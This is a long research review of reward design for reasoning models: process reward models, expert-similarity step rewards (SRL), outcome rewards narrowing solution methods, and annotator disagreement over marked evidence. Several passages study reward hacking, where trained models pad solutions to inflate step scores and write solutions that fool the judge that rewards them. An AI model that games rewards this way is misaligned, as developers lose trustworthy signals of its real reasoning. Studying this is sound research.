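PRISM reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. If these wrongful rejections were independent, the chance that a correct ten-step solution had at least one step rejected would rise from about 35% to 74%. The real figures should be lower because wrongful rejections probably cluster in certain solutions, but those solutions could well be the unusual ones.

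Agrawal and colleagues argue that rejecting valid steps matters much less than accepting invalid ones. They consider a reward model that accepts or rejects whole solutions, with one of the accepted solutions chosen at random. If p is the share of attempts that are sound and α is the share of unsound attempts that it accepts, then with enough attempts the chance of choosing a sound one approaches

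p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

as long as the model accepts every sound attempt. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the limit is one in three, however many attempts there are. If the model instead rejects every unsound attempt and some of the sound ones, the limit is 1. Wrong rejections then only mean that more attempts are needed.

The argument holds when the PRM accepts at least some of the sound attempts at each problem. If the PRM always rejects the only valid route a model can find, extra attempts don't help. Training, unlike choosing among finished attempts, can also make a rejected route rarer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off as a limitation but did not examine which valid steps PRISM rejected.

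A 1.5B model solved 42.5% of grade-school problems when trained with the PRISM PRM, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original PRM. Results on harder tests were mixed. One competition score rose from 3.6% to 9.6%, but those percentages fit a test of 83 questions, which would mean eight correct answers instead of three. On olympiad problems, accuracy fell from 5.0% to 4.0%. The comparison didn't include a model trained on final answers alone, so it doesn't show whether either PRM was better than none.

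### Skipped work and corrected mistakes

None of these results separates valid steps by how unusual they are, but the labelling rules show that two kinds of valid step are at particular risk.

Labeling rules differ on skipped work. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, labels a step bad if it takes extensive effort to verify, even if the step is correct. This rule is even more explicit than Lightman's. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for proofs to mark the first step without a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training continued, the number of times the verifier marked an earlier step than ProcessBench did rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to the different rules, though nobody has checked those early marks by hand.

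A process reward model (PRM) may reject a step because it misinterprets the step or because the step is in fact under-explained. A teacher might want the missing explanation, but for someone who only needs a correct result, the penalty discourages efficient reasoning.

The second kind is a step that corrects an earlier error. Uesato's labels mark everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, including a later correction. Lightman's annotators usually stopped at the first negative step, and the Qwen team deleted everything after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines any continuation of a solution as erroneous once the solution contains a logical error.

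That is reasonable for judging whether a finished solution is free of errors, but it works less well for a model that reasons by trial and error. Suppose such a model writes "half the perimeter is 22", then "no, 42 / 2 is 21", and finishes correctly. If the PRM gives the first statement a score of 0.05 and everything else 1, multiplying the scores gives the whole solution 0.05. *VersaPRM* allows a good step to correct an earlier one. Monte Carlo labels can also credit a correction, because continuations from that point are likely to succeed.

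### Earning step rewards without reasoning better

A model trained on step scores can raise its reward by writing more steps that are hard to fault. The gain depends on how the software combines the scores. Suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95, and the model adds six harmless restatements of the question, each scoring 0.99.

| Way of combining the scores | Four steps | With six restatements |
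|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.55 | 9.49 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The doubtful step is no more likely to be correct, but the sum has more than doubled. The process version of group-relative training has a similar weakness, because every extra step with an above-average score raises the advantage of the steps before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the step reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. That reward is never positive, so restatements gain nothing, but a valid solution that needs many steps is also at a disadvantage.

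Lightman and colleagues ran into safe but unproductive steps while collecting their labels. In the first phase, annotators judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". No PRM reward was involved, so this isn't a case of a model learning to exploit one, but it shows that a solution can make little progress even when people approve each step. In the second phase, the researchers had the model write whole solutions in advance.

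*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested how the rule for combining PRM scores affects training. Its method uses the scores to decide which of a model's attempts to train on. Selecting by the sum of the scores gave an average accuracy of 50.6%, and selecting by the lowest score gave 50.9%. Both did worse than selecting by the average score, and the paper attributes the sum's weakness to its bias towards longer solutions. The average can also reward padding, as the table shows, and the method increased the number of steps. The paper therefore compared the method with selection by number of steps alone, to check whether the gain came only from longer answers.

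Uesato and colleagues trained a model directly on step scores. At each point the model wrote 96 possible next steps, and the software kept the one with the highest PRM score, up to a limit of 15 steps. When it answered each question once, the trained model was wrong 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.2% for a model trained on whole solutions chosen by the answer-based reward model. A preference for safe steps could explain the gap, because the PRM scores whether the work so far is correct, not whether it is getting closer to an answer. But the PRM was also trained on far less data, and the two models were almost equal when each made 96 attempts per question and the attempts were reranked.

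Outcome rewards don't prevent padding either. In one of Uesato's examples, a model trained only on final answers wrote about a dozen nearly identical sentences about the number of boys and girls in a class, several of them false, before giving the correct total.

### Letting the final answer decide

A common precaution is to use step scores only in combination with the correctness of the final answer. HaPRL and CoEvoKG do this by giving no reward to attempts with wrong answers. However, when every attempt in a group reaches the correct answer, the step scores alone still determine which attempts training encourages.

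Rizvi and colleagues avoid that problem when they use SPARE's labels to train a model. In each pair of solutions, the preferred one has the right answer and a higher average step label, and the other has the wrong answer. A correct solution is never the less preferred one, so even if SPARE wrongly rejected every step of the perpendicular route, training would not directly push the model away from it, though the route might never appear as a preferred example. Across four tasks, this method scored 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points higher than training on pairs chosen by the answer alone.

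*Beyond Correctness* also uses the PRM cautiously. It keeps right and wrong answers in balance and uses the PRM's scores only to choose answers within each group, so a low score should usually remove a valid solution from the training data without making it a negative example. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trains the PRM to connect each step to the final result, and tracks the length and repetitiveness of a model's responses during training, which would help reveal padding.

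Other developers reward only the result, as DeepSeek did for the reasoning stage of R1. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to make step rewards work on logic and linear algebra, including scores from a language model, checks on intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. None helped across three model sizes and two datasets, and signals that seemed plausible for one task did not carry over to the other.

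A proof has no separate final answer to check, so *LeanPRM* pairs each written step with a line of code for the proof checker Lean and labels the step by whether the line passes. Lean's check doesn't depend on which route a proof takes, but the translation into Lean can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it is labeled "incorrect" because the Lean line cites the theorem in a form that the installed library doesn't accept.

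## Models rewarded for resembling an expert's next step

An annotator who judges a model's own steps can accept one that uses the perpendicular even when the reference solution uses Heron's formula. Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), which Deng and colleagues at Google and UCLA published in October 2025, instead rewards the model according to how much text its next step shares with an expert's. This reward should therefore be more likely than others of its kind to penalise alternative routes.

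The expert in the mathematics experiments was an AI model, DeepSeek R1, which developed much of its reasoning through outcome rewards. Any blind spots that the training passes on therefore come from R1, and only indirectly from humans.

### Continuing someone else's solution

Deng and colleagues started from 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by R1. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the solutions as numbered steps with short titles. Software then turned each solution into a series of exercises. In each one, the model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons privately for as long as it likes, and writes the next step. The reward is

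2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two steps and M is the length of the text they share. To find M, the software takes the longest stretch that appears in both steps, then looks for further matches on either side of it. A response in the wrong format earns −1. No part of the reward checks whether the step is true.

Each exercise begins with the expert's earlier steps, so the model gets a lot of practice at carrying out a route but very little at choosing one. If R1 began the triangle problem with Heron's formula, every later exercise continues that solution, and the model can choose the perpendicular instead only at the first step. Deng and colleagues also found that showing the model the title of the expert's next step improved results. A title such as "Apply Heron's formula" would remove even that choice.

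### When a wrong step scores higher

Even when a model follows the expert's route, the amount of text its step shares with the expert's is a poor test of whether the step is right. Suppose the expert writes a(b+c), and a group of four attempts produces the steps below, with lengths given in characters.

| Model's step | Correct? | M | T | Reward | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
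| a(b+c) | Yes | 6 | 12 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| a(b-c) | No | 5 | 12 | 0.83 | +0.21 |
| ab+ac | Yes | 4 | 11 | 0.73 | −0.63 |
| b+c | No | 3 | 9 | 0.67 | −1.11 |

Training on this group would make the sign error more likely and the correct expansion less likely.

Real steps are longer, and a mistaken method usually changes much of the text, so it will often lower the reward noticeably. But one wrong sign in a 200-character step lowers the reward only from 1 to 0.995, while a correct step in different words could lose half the reward.

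*RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes the same weakness in agents that operate websites. Text similarity can reward clicking the element next to the right one, or opening an almost identical address with the wrong date. For example, "click(41)" and "click(42)" would score 0.89. The researchers replaced text similarity with rules that give 1 for an exact match, 0.7 if the core of the action is right, 0.3 for the right kind of action with a wrong key detail, and 0 otherwise. These rules handle near misses better, but they still compare the agent with a single successful run. If two buttons lead to the same page, the one the successful run didn't use would probably earn 0.3.

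Liu and colleagues also note that when every attempt is wrong, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage. They leave such groups out of the comparison and train the model directly on the right action. SRL drops a group only if its scores are nearly equal, so it can still reinforce the wrong step that looks most like the expert's.

### What SRL gained

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and their columns average 32 attempts at each question. Minerva is a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems. The last column is the paper's overall average, which also includes one attempt at each competition using the model's most likely output.

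| Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 34.9 | 24.6 |
| Imitating R1's full reasoning | 26.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| Imitating R1's final solutions | 36.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| Imitating final solutions, then outcome reward | 37.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 30.1 | 17.4 |
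| Outcome reward, starting partway through R1's solution | 52.5 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 35.3 | 26.6 |
| SRL | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 | 36.4 | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 36.4 | 28.3 |

Imitation made the model much worse, and the outcome reward barely changed its average. SRL followed by the outcome reward did best. The same sequence also raised a 3B model's average from 16.4% to 19.5%, while outcome training alone raised it to 17.7%.

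SRL's lead over the outcome reward is smaller than the last column shows. That column lists SRL's average as 27.6, but its seven scores in the paper average 26.9, so the average or one of the scores is probably a misprint. Three of the seven scores come from single attempts at short competitions, and one more right answer on AIME adds 3.3 points. On the three scores averaged over 32 attempts, SRL clearly beat the outcome reward on AIME 2024 and was slightly behind it on the other two.

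The row for starting partway through R1's solution is the most useful comparison for anyone worried about alternative routes. This method, called R³, gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and rewards it only for reaching the right answer, so the model isn't penalized for finishing a different way. The model starts near the end of the solution at first, and from earlier points as training continues. R³'s average was within a point of SRL's, so expert solutions can apparently provide much of the benefit without a reward for resembling them.

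Other versions of SRL did worse. When it compared the whole solution with the expert's instead of comparing each step, SRL averaged 25.9%. Without the filter that drops groups with nearly equal scores, it averaged 24.7%, about the same as the untrained model. Deng and colleagues explain that such groups carry little information. The filter may also keep trivial differences in wording from producing large advantages.

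They did not run a wrong-marks control, which here would mean rewarding the model for resembling steps from unrelated solutions. They also did not test whether the trained model could still solve problems using methods that R1 had not used.

### Why a crude score can still teach something

A model learns nothing from an outcome reward on a problem it never solves. Rewarding it for resembling an expert's next step is an improvement, even if this is only a rough guide to one working solution, because the model has no successful alternatives to penalise yet. The objection that this reward penalises valid alternatives is stronger once the model can solve the problem in its own way.

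The model's private reasoning isn't scored, so the model can also use it to try the perpendicular, compare the two methods and then write the step with Heron's formula. Deng and colleagues give examples of trained models planning ahead, changing course and checking their work, although the models' solutions did not get longer.

A later stage of outcome training can also restore other routes, since any solution with the right answer then earns full reward, but it can only reinforce routes that the model still tries. In the table, outcome training barely improved the model that had imitated R1's final solutions, and its performance stayed well below its level before imitation. SRL evidently did less damage than imitation, but nobody counted the routes before and after each stage.

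### Programs that look alike

SRL can also train agents that write software. Deng and colleagues used 5,000 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed bugs, and scored only the commands their agent issued. When shown the right files, their model fixed 14.8% of a set of real software bugs, while a model that started from the same weights but imitated a different set of sessions fixed 8.4%. They did not train an agent with an outcome reward, partly because testing each fix is slow.

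*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same text score to models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. Language models wrote the reference solutions, and software inserted some errors so that the solutions would include recoveries from them. As in SRL, the score covers only the action, not the reasoning before it. He, Ding and colleagues argue that this lets the model explore different ways of thinking as long as they lead to the correct executable outcome.

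The score does not measure the outcome, though. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the reference program is the first line of this table.

| Program | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| sum(range(1,11)) | 55 | 1.00 |
| sum(range(1,10)) | 45 | 0.94 |
| 10*11//2 | 55 | 0.25 |

The second program contains a common mistake, because Python's range excludes its upper limit. The third uses a formula that a mathematician might well prefer. Running the programs and comparing their results would give the third full marks and catch the mistake in the second, unless the wrong program happened to produce the right number.

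Training with this reward still improved 12 of 14 scores across two models that had already learned to imitate the reference solutions. The larger model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 70.4% to 84.7%, but its AMC 2023 score fell from 68.1% to 64.0%. The gains can't be credited to the text score alone, because this second stage of training also used a different set of problems, and He and colleagues did not run a version with only an outcome reward.

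Scoring the reasoning by its wording seems to work less well. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, tested a reward that divides the number of distinct words shared by the model's reasoning and a reference by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It ignores word order, so "the drug caused the rash" and "the rash caused the drug" would match perfectly. This reward was less effective than one based on the chain of medical facts linking the question to the answer.

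Another problem is that steps that resemble the reference may accomplish nothing. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose retries and routine page visits repeatedly match the reference. Its method gives partial credit to steps in failed attempts, but only when they match a point further along the reference than any already credited, so repetition earns nothing. The rule also assumes that the order matters, so an agent that sensibly did the reference's third step before its second would get no credit for the second.

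### DeepSeek's case against copying people

DeepSeek R1, the expert in SRL, came from a project whose researchers wanted to avoid this kind of training. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that human reasoning examples limit what a model can discover, are slow to collect, and introduce human cognitive biases. They therefore trained R1-Zero on outcomes without first giving it examples to imitate. They add in the supplement that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn, which people do but rarely write down.

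R1-Zero's results partly support this view. The final R1 started again from the same base model and was trained first on a few thousand human-style examples, then with reinforcement learning and further rounds of training. The table compares R1-Zero with three stages of R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
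| Chinese high school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The fairest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning, since the main difference is whether the model was first trained on the examples. R1-Zero was better at mathematics and science but worse at programming. Even the final R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. One would expect this if training on human-style examples had kept R1 from using some good ways of reasoning, but the two models also differed in how long they trained and in other parts of the reward. Guo and colleagues attribute the weak scores right after training on the examples to having too few examples.

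Guo and colleagues rewarded R1 for the share of its words in the right language, to keep it from mixing languages as R1-Zero had. The reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. That trade-off is worthwhile if someone has to check the work.

Human writing also influenced R1-Zero, even though it was trained without examples. Its base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code from the web, including some answers written by OpenAI's models. The supplement describes reinforcement learning as picking out good solutions from the plausible ones that the model can already write because of this earlier training.

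Some AI proofs from 2026 used constructions that experts had not anticipated, but this does not show which kind of reward leads models to find such constructions.

DeepSeek rejected PRMs for mostly practical reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more resources and complicates the process. These reasons do not include the objection that PRMs penalise valid alternatives. SRL avoids the third problem because its score is a fixed formula, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on solutions that divide neatly into steps.

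DeepSeek's own work also gives strong evidence that a small model can gain far more from imitating a strong model's solutions than from finding its own. The team trained one 32B model with outcome rewards for more than 10,000 updates and another, from the same family, to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1. On AIME 2024, the first scored 47.0% and the second 72.6%. The second also did better on science and programming. Deng and colleagues saw imitation fail with about a thousand solutions and a 7B model, so the number of examples and the size of the model probably matter a great deal.

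### Outcome rewards narrow the routes too

An outcome reward gives every correct solution the same score, but training on it can still make a valid method rarer. Suppose a model chooses Heron's formula and the perpendicular method equally often, and succeeds 80% of the time with the first and 10% with the second. Most of the perpendicular attempts fail and get negative advantages, so the model will tend to abandon that method before it becomes good at it, even though the fault was in the execution.

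Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* They selected problems with at least three distinct solution methods and had GPT-5.2 sort a model's correct solutions by method. Its judgements agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. The table shows the average number of methods among 16 correct solutions. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of olympiad problems.

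| Model | Methods used | Accuracy, one attempt (%) | Solved within 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.30 | 15.2 | 60.3 |
| After outcome reward | 1.79 | 27.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.96 | 19.1 | 66.5 |
| After outcome reward | 1.76 | 37.1 | 71.7 |

After training, both models used fewer methods but solved more problems, even when they had 32 attempts. Using fewer methods may still be a drawback, because Lee and colleagues also found that when sets of candidate solutions were equal in number and average quality, those covering more methods were more likely to yield the right answer. The methods were counted on problems that the 3B model could already solve at least 16 times, so the counts may not describe what happens on hard ones.

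*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports a similar decline. Among correct solutions to grade-school problems, a score for the variety of equations fell from 0.59 to 0.38 after outcome training. The score also fell on five other sets of problems. This measure is less direct, since two solutions can use the same method with different equations.

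Lee and colleagues found that rewording a solution was enough to make such surface measures rate two solutions with the same method as less similar than two with different methods. They did not test the 2M/T score, but it probably has the same weakness, so SRL may penalise a paraphrase of the expert's method more than a different method in similar notation.

Rewarding variety directly did not solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues trained models to vary their wording or equations, the models mostly produced more versions of the same methods. They then had a Qwen model group each problem's correct solutions by method and gave a bonus to solutions in small groups. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, counted between 1.43 and 1.50 methods, fewer than with the outcome reward alone. The Qwen model counted between 1.66 and 1.79 because the trained model had learned to write solutions that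 looked different to the judge rewarding it.

Neither study of diversity included a model trained by imitation or with a reward for matching an expert's steps, so it is unknown whether SRL narrows a model's methods more than an outcome reward does. Researchers could find out with a simple experiment. They would train copies of one model in each of these ways, count the methods in the copies' correct solutions, and test each copy on problems where the expert's usual method doesn't work.

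*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) tries to guide a model's choice of method without comparing it to an expert's solution. The model first states a strategy, and a separate reward model estimates how likely that strategy is to lead to a correct solution. The reward model is trained on counts of how often strategies succeeded when tried, and on examples that contain deliberate errors. The perpendicular would not score lower for differing from R1's solution. But as with Monte Carlo labels, its score would depend on how well the model doing the trials could carry it out.

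## Annotators who mark different evidence for the same label

A model trained with SRL learns one expert's way of solving a problem. Many datasets of marked evidence instead use several annotators, who often mark different evidence even when they agree on the answer. Whoever builds the training set then has to pick one person's marks or combine them, and that choice affects which evidence the model learns to use.

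### Six groups of annotators and 16 models

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked whether the words a model relies on match some people's reasons better than others'. Through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, they recruited six groups of annotators defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Each person labelled about ten items and marked the words that justified each label. Every item had one annotator from each group.

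The final data came from 744 people, after Jakobsen and colleagues excluded others, mostly because their answers about ethnicity didn't match the group they were recruited for. Many of these people had been listed as Latino but described themselves as White, so the boundaries between the groups are rough.

The annotators labeled 480 customer review sentences from DynaSent, 263 film review sentences from SST-2, and 500 multiple-choice common-sense questions from CoS-E. The researchers compared marks only on items where all six annotators had chosen the same answer, which left 209 from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E. Even on these items, people marked different words. On the two sentiment datasets, DynaSent and SST-2, the marks of younger Black annotators matched other groups' marks least.

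The researchers then trained 16 language models on the labels alone. For each annotator group, they used attribution methods to select each model's most influential words, taking the same share of the sentence that the group had marked on average. The F1 overlap between these words and the group's marks averaged 0.29 across the models, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. On the sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within every ethnic group, except White annotators on SST-2. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models align best with older and White annotators.

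A simpler explanation is that a group that marks more words will get a higher F1 score, even if the model's choices are unrelated to the group's reasons. If an annotator marks 30% of the words and software picks 30% at random, the expected F1 is about 0.30. If both shares are 35%, it is about 0.35.

| Dataset and ethnic group | Words marked by older annotators (%) | Words marked by younger annotators (%) | Better match with the models |
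|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent, Black | 33.7 | 32.5 | Older |
| DynaSent, Latino | 31.5 | 29.8 | Older |
| DynaSent, White | 34.7 | 29.1 | Older |
| SST-2, Black | 32.1 | 25.1 | Older |
| SST-2, Latino | 30.7 | 27.8 | Older |
| SST-2, White | 29.1 | 32.7 | Younger |

In all six comparisons, the models more closely matched the group that had marked more words. The percentage of words marked differed between groups by at most 5.6 points on DynaSent and 7.6 on SST-2, enough to produce a gap of about 0.054 by chance. On CoS-E, where the groups marked similar amounts, the models matched them about equally well. This isn't conclusive because the percentages cover all the items, not just those with full agreement. Subtracting the score for randomly chosen words would show how much of the gap remains.

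An average of 0.29 is also close to what random choice would give, so the models may not have matched anyone's reasons very well. Larger models tended to match people's marks less closely, and the gap between groups did not shrink with size.

The models weren't trained on the marks, so the study can't show what a model would learn from one group's marks. Jakobsen and colleagues worry that a model that is equally accurate for everyone could still be less robust for people who rely on different evidence than it does. To test this, researchers could train a separate copy of a model on each group's marks and compare the copies on new text written by members of each group.

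### Two lawyers reading the same facts

Experts disagree too. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two lawyers who specialize in human rights to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention that the applicant said had been violated, the lawyers predicted the court's decision and marked the facts that supported their prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

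The researchers measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. One lawyer marked 485 words per pair on average and the other 373, in documents of about 2,800 words.

Xu and colleagues divide the possible causes into those in the data and those in the annotator. The data can be ambiguous because the law allows several interpretations, unclear because of how court staff summarised the facts, or incomplete because the annotator lacks context. Annotators can make careless mistakes, have different opinions and experience, or change their minds over time. The law can also change between the judgment and the annotation.

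Missing context seems to have mattered most. Average kappa was 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's database, usually because they were secondary to the main complaint, and 0.28 for the rest. It was 0.15 for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and 0.26 for other articles. Article 6 has many parts, and the lawyers didn't know which one the applicant had invoked. If one lawyer marked facts about delays and the other marked facts about access to a defence lawyer, each could have been right about a different part of the article. More precise instructions would help here, but training a model on both sets of marks would hide the problem.

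The lawyers' marks agreed more when the judges had been divided (0.34) than when they had not (0.22). The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that the law had since become settled. They were also surprised to find that the marks agreed more when the lawyers' predictions differed. But the paper's description of how it coded the predictions implies the reverse, so this result is best set aside.

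Six classifiers trained on the court's decisions agreed with the two lawyers even less than the lawyers agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.12 with one lawyer and 0.09 with the other. Giving the classifiers the text of the relevant article raised their F1 from about 66 to 74 but hardly changed this agreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be right for the wrong reasons. That is possible, but the lawyers agreed so little that a poor match with either one is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

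### What merging keeps and what it deletes

Developers usually merge several annotators' marks into one target. Suppose three annotators agree that a film review is negative. All three mark "lazy script", two also mark "dull ending", and the third marks "checking my watch" instead. The table shows what share of its attention a model should give each phrase under each merging method, with the shares adding up to 1.

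| Phrase | Annotators | Majority vote | Union | Intersection | Average | Sharpened average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lazy script" | 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| "dull ending" | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| "checking my watch" | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| A plot summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Majority vote deletes "checking my watch", though it is good evidence that an annotator marked. The training would then penalise a model for using it. The intersection also deletes "dull ending". The union keeps all three phrases, but it trains the model to attend to all of them when any one would be enough.

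Similarly, averaging can't distinguish two passages that each support the answer alone from two that are needed together. If half the annotators mark passage A in the bridge document and half mark passage B, the target is 0.5 for each. The target is the same if everyone marks both because the answer needs both. Datasets such as FEVER avoid this problem by recording separate sets of evidence. An explanation loss could also avoid it by comparing the model with each annotator separately and counting only the smallest difference.

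Kamp and colleagues compared the union of annotators' marks with the intersection on hate speech and concluded that the union is preferable, but its apparent advantage came from weaker baselines. Training on the union improved ModernBERT's F1 by 22%, compared with 14% for the intersection. However, the baseline was 0.499 in the union experiment and 0.547 in the intersection experiment, even though the baseline models didn't use any marks. The final scores were about 0.61 with the union and 0.62 with the intersection. Pythia showed the same pattern, and the other two models scored about the same with either method.

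### Marks that reduced a bias

The hate speech in that comparison came from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named any group it targeted. If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that justified the label. The researchers averaged these marks and then sharpened the result, as in the last column of the table above. The sharpening setting in that column is invented, but the researchers tuned theirs on held-back posts.

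They wanted to correct a fault in hate speech classifiers, which often treat the name of a frequently attacked group as a sign of abuse. The next table shows the effect of training attention on the marks, for BERT and an older kind of network. The three bias scores give the percent chance that a model rates an abusive post as more abusive than a normal one. Each combines the results for ten groups and gives extra weight to the groups the model handles worst.

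| Measure | BERT, no marks | BERT, marks | Older network, no marks | Older network, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.0 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Both posts mention the group | 76.2 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Only the normal post mentions it | 70.9 | 74.5 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Only the abusive post mentions it | 75.7 | 76.3 | 66.8 | 67.4 |

Accuracy barely changed, but BERT became considerably better at telling abusive posts about a group from harmless ones. Five of the six bias scores improved, although the paper's text says all six did. The exception matters because it measures how readily the older network misclassifies a harmless mention of a group as abuse.

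Mathew and colleagues credit the group names among the marked words, but another part of the training may have helped more. Nobody marked words in normal posts, so the researchers trained BERT to spread its attention evenly over each of those posts. This discouraged BERT from concentrating on a group's name in a harmless post, whatever the annotators had marked in other posts. BERT's attention also matched the human marks less well after training, as its F1 fell from 49.7 to 41.1. A control that used random marks in the abusive posts and kept the even target for normal ones would show how much the human marks contributed.

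The same procedure can also pass on a bias. Mathew and colleagues note that African American users often use a word among themselves that is a slur when others use it. Suppose two annotators don't recognise this usage and mark the word as offensive, while a third recognises it and labels the post normal. The majority label is "offensive", and the training target excludes the third annotator's judgement.

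### Keeping the disagreement

Recent work has tried to preserve such differences. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post about immigration that two annotators labelled hateful and a third labelled merely offensive. Only the third marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so a majority vote would discard those marks. A model trained on merged marks and labels classified the post as hateful and did not highlight the three words. A model trained on graded marks and labels, which reflect how many annotators chose each word and label, highlighted all three and classified the post as offensive.

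The researchers compared several kinds of marks on HateXplain and on a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments about politicians, each annotated by two experts. The table gives results for a method that trains attention to match the marks. The third column shows the average probability the model gave to the annotators' labels, weighted by the votes for each label.

| Marks | English accuracy (%) | Match with English votes (%) | Portuguese accuracy (%) |
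|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6 | 64.4 | 90.4 |
| Union | 67.4 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| Random words | 65.9 | 67.6 | 90.4 |
| Graded, cross-entropy loss | 68.7 | 70.2 | 89.6 |
| Graded, KL-divergence loss | 68.4 | 69.4 | 90.9 |

Keeping the disagreement did not clearly improve accuracy. It helped the English model predict how annotators would divide, but random marks produced more than half of that gain. The models with graded marks were also trained on graded labels, which directly show how people voted, so the gain may not come from the marks. Muscato and colleagues used one random seed, and their significance tests compare ways of measuring performance instead of ways of training.

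A second method first trains the model to predict hidden marks. With this method, graded marks gave 71.4% or 91.8% accuracy on Portuguese, depending on the loss, while majority vote gave 90.2%. The choice of loss evidently matters at least as much as how the marks are combined.

Graded marks are still averages across annotators, so they don't show which words each person used together. These results therefore don't show whether it would help to treat each person's evidence as a separate, valid justification for the label.

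### Telling another valid reason from a mistake

Preserving every mark also preserves the annotators' mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to separate mistakes from valid differences. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label they chose. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label.

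Annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own explanations, while a majority of the other three annotators accepted 82.8%. The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. By this rule, 188 of the 500 items contained an error, but many items kept more than one valid label.

In one item, a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators judge whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction because the price in the text is 5 or 6 cents. That annotator later rejected the explanation, since a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, but two of the other three accepted it. Majority approval would have kept the explanation even though the annotator who wrote it had recognised the mistake. But annotators can also be wrong to reject their own explanations, because they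 may abandon a sound but unusual reason after seeing three people give a different one.

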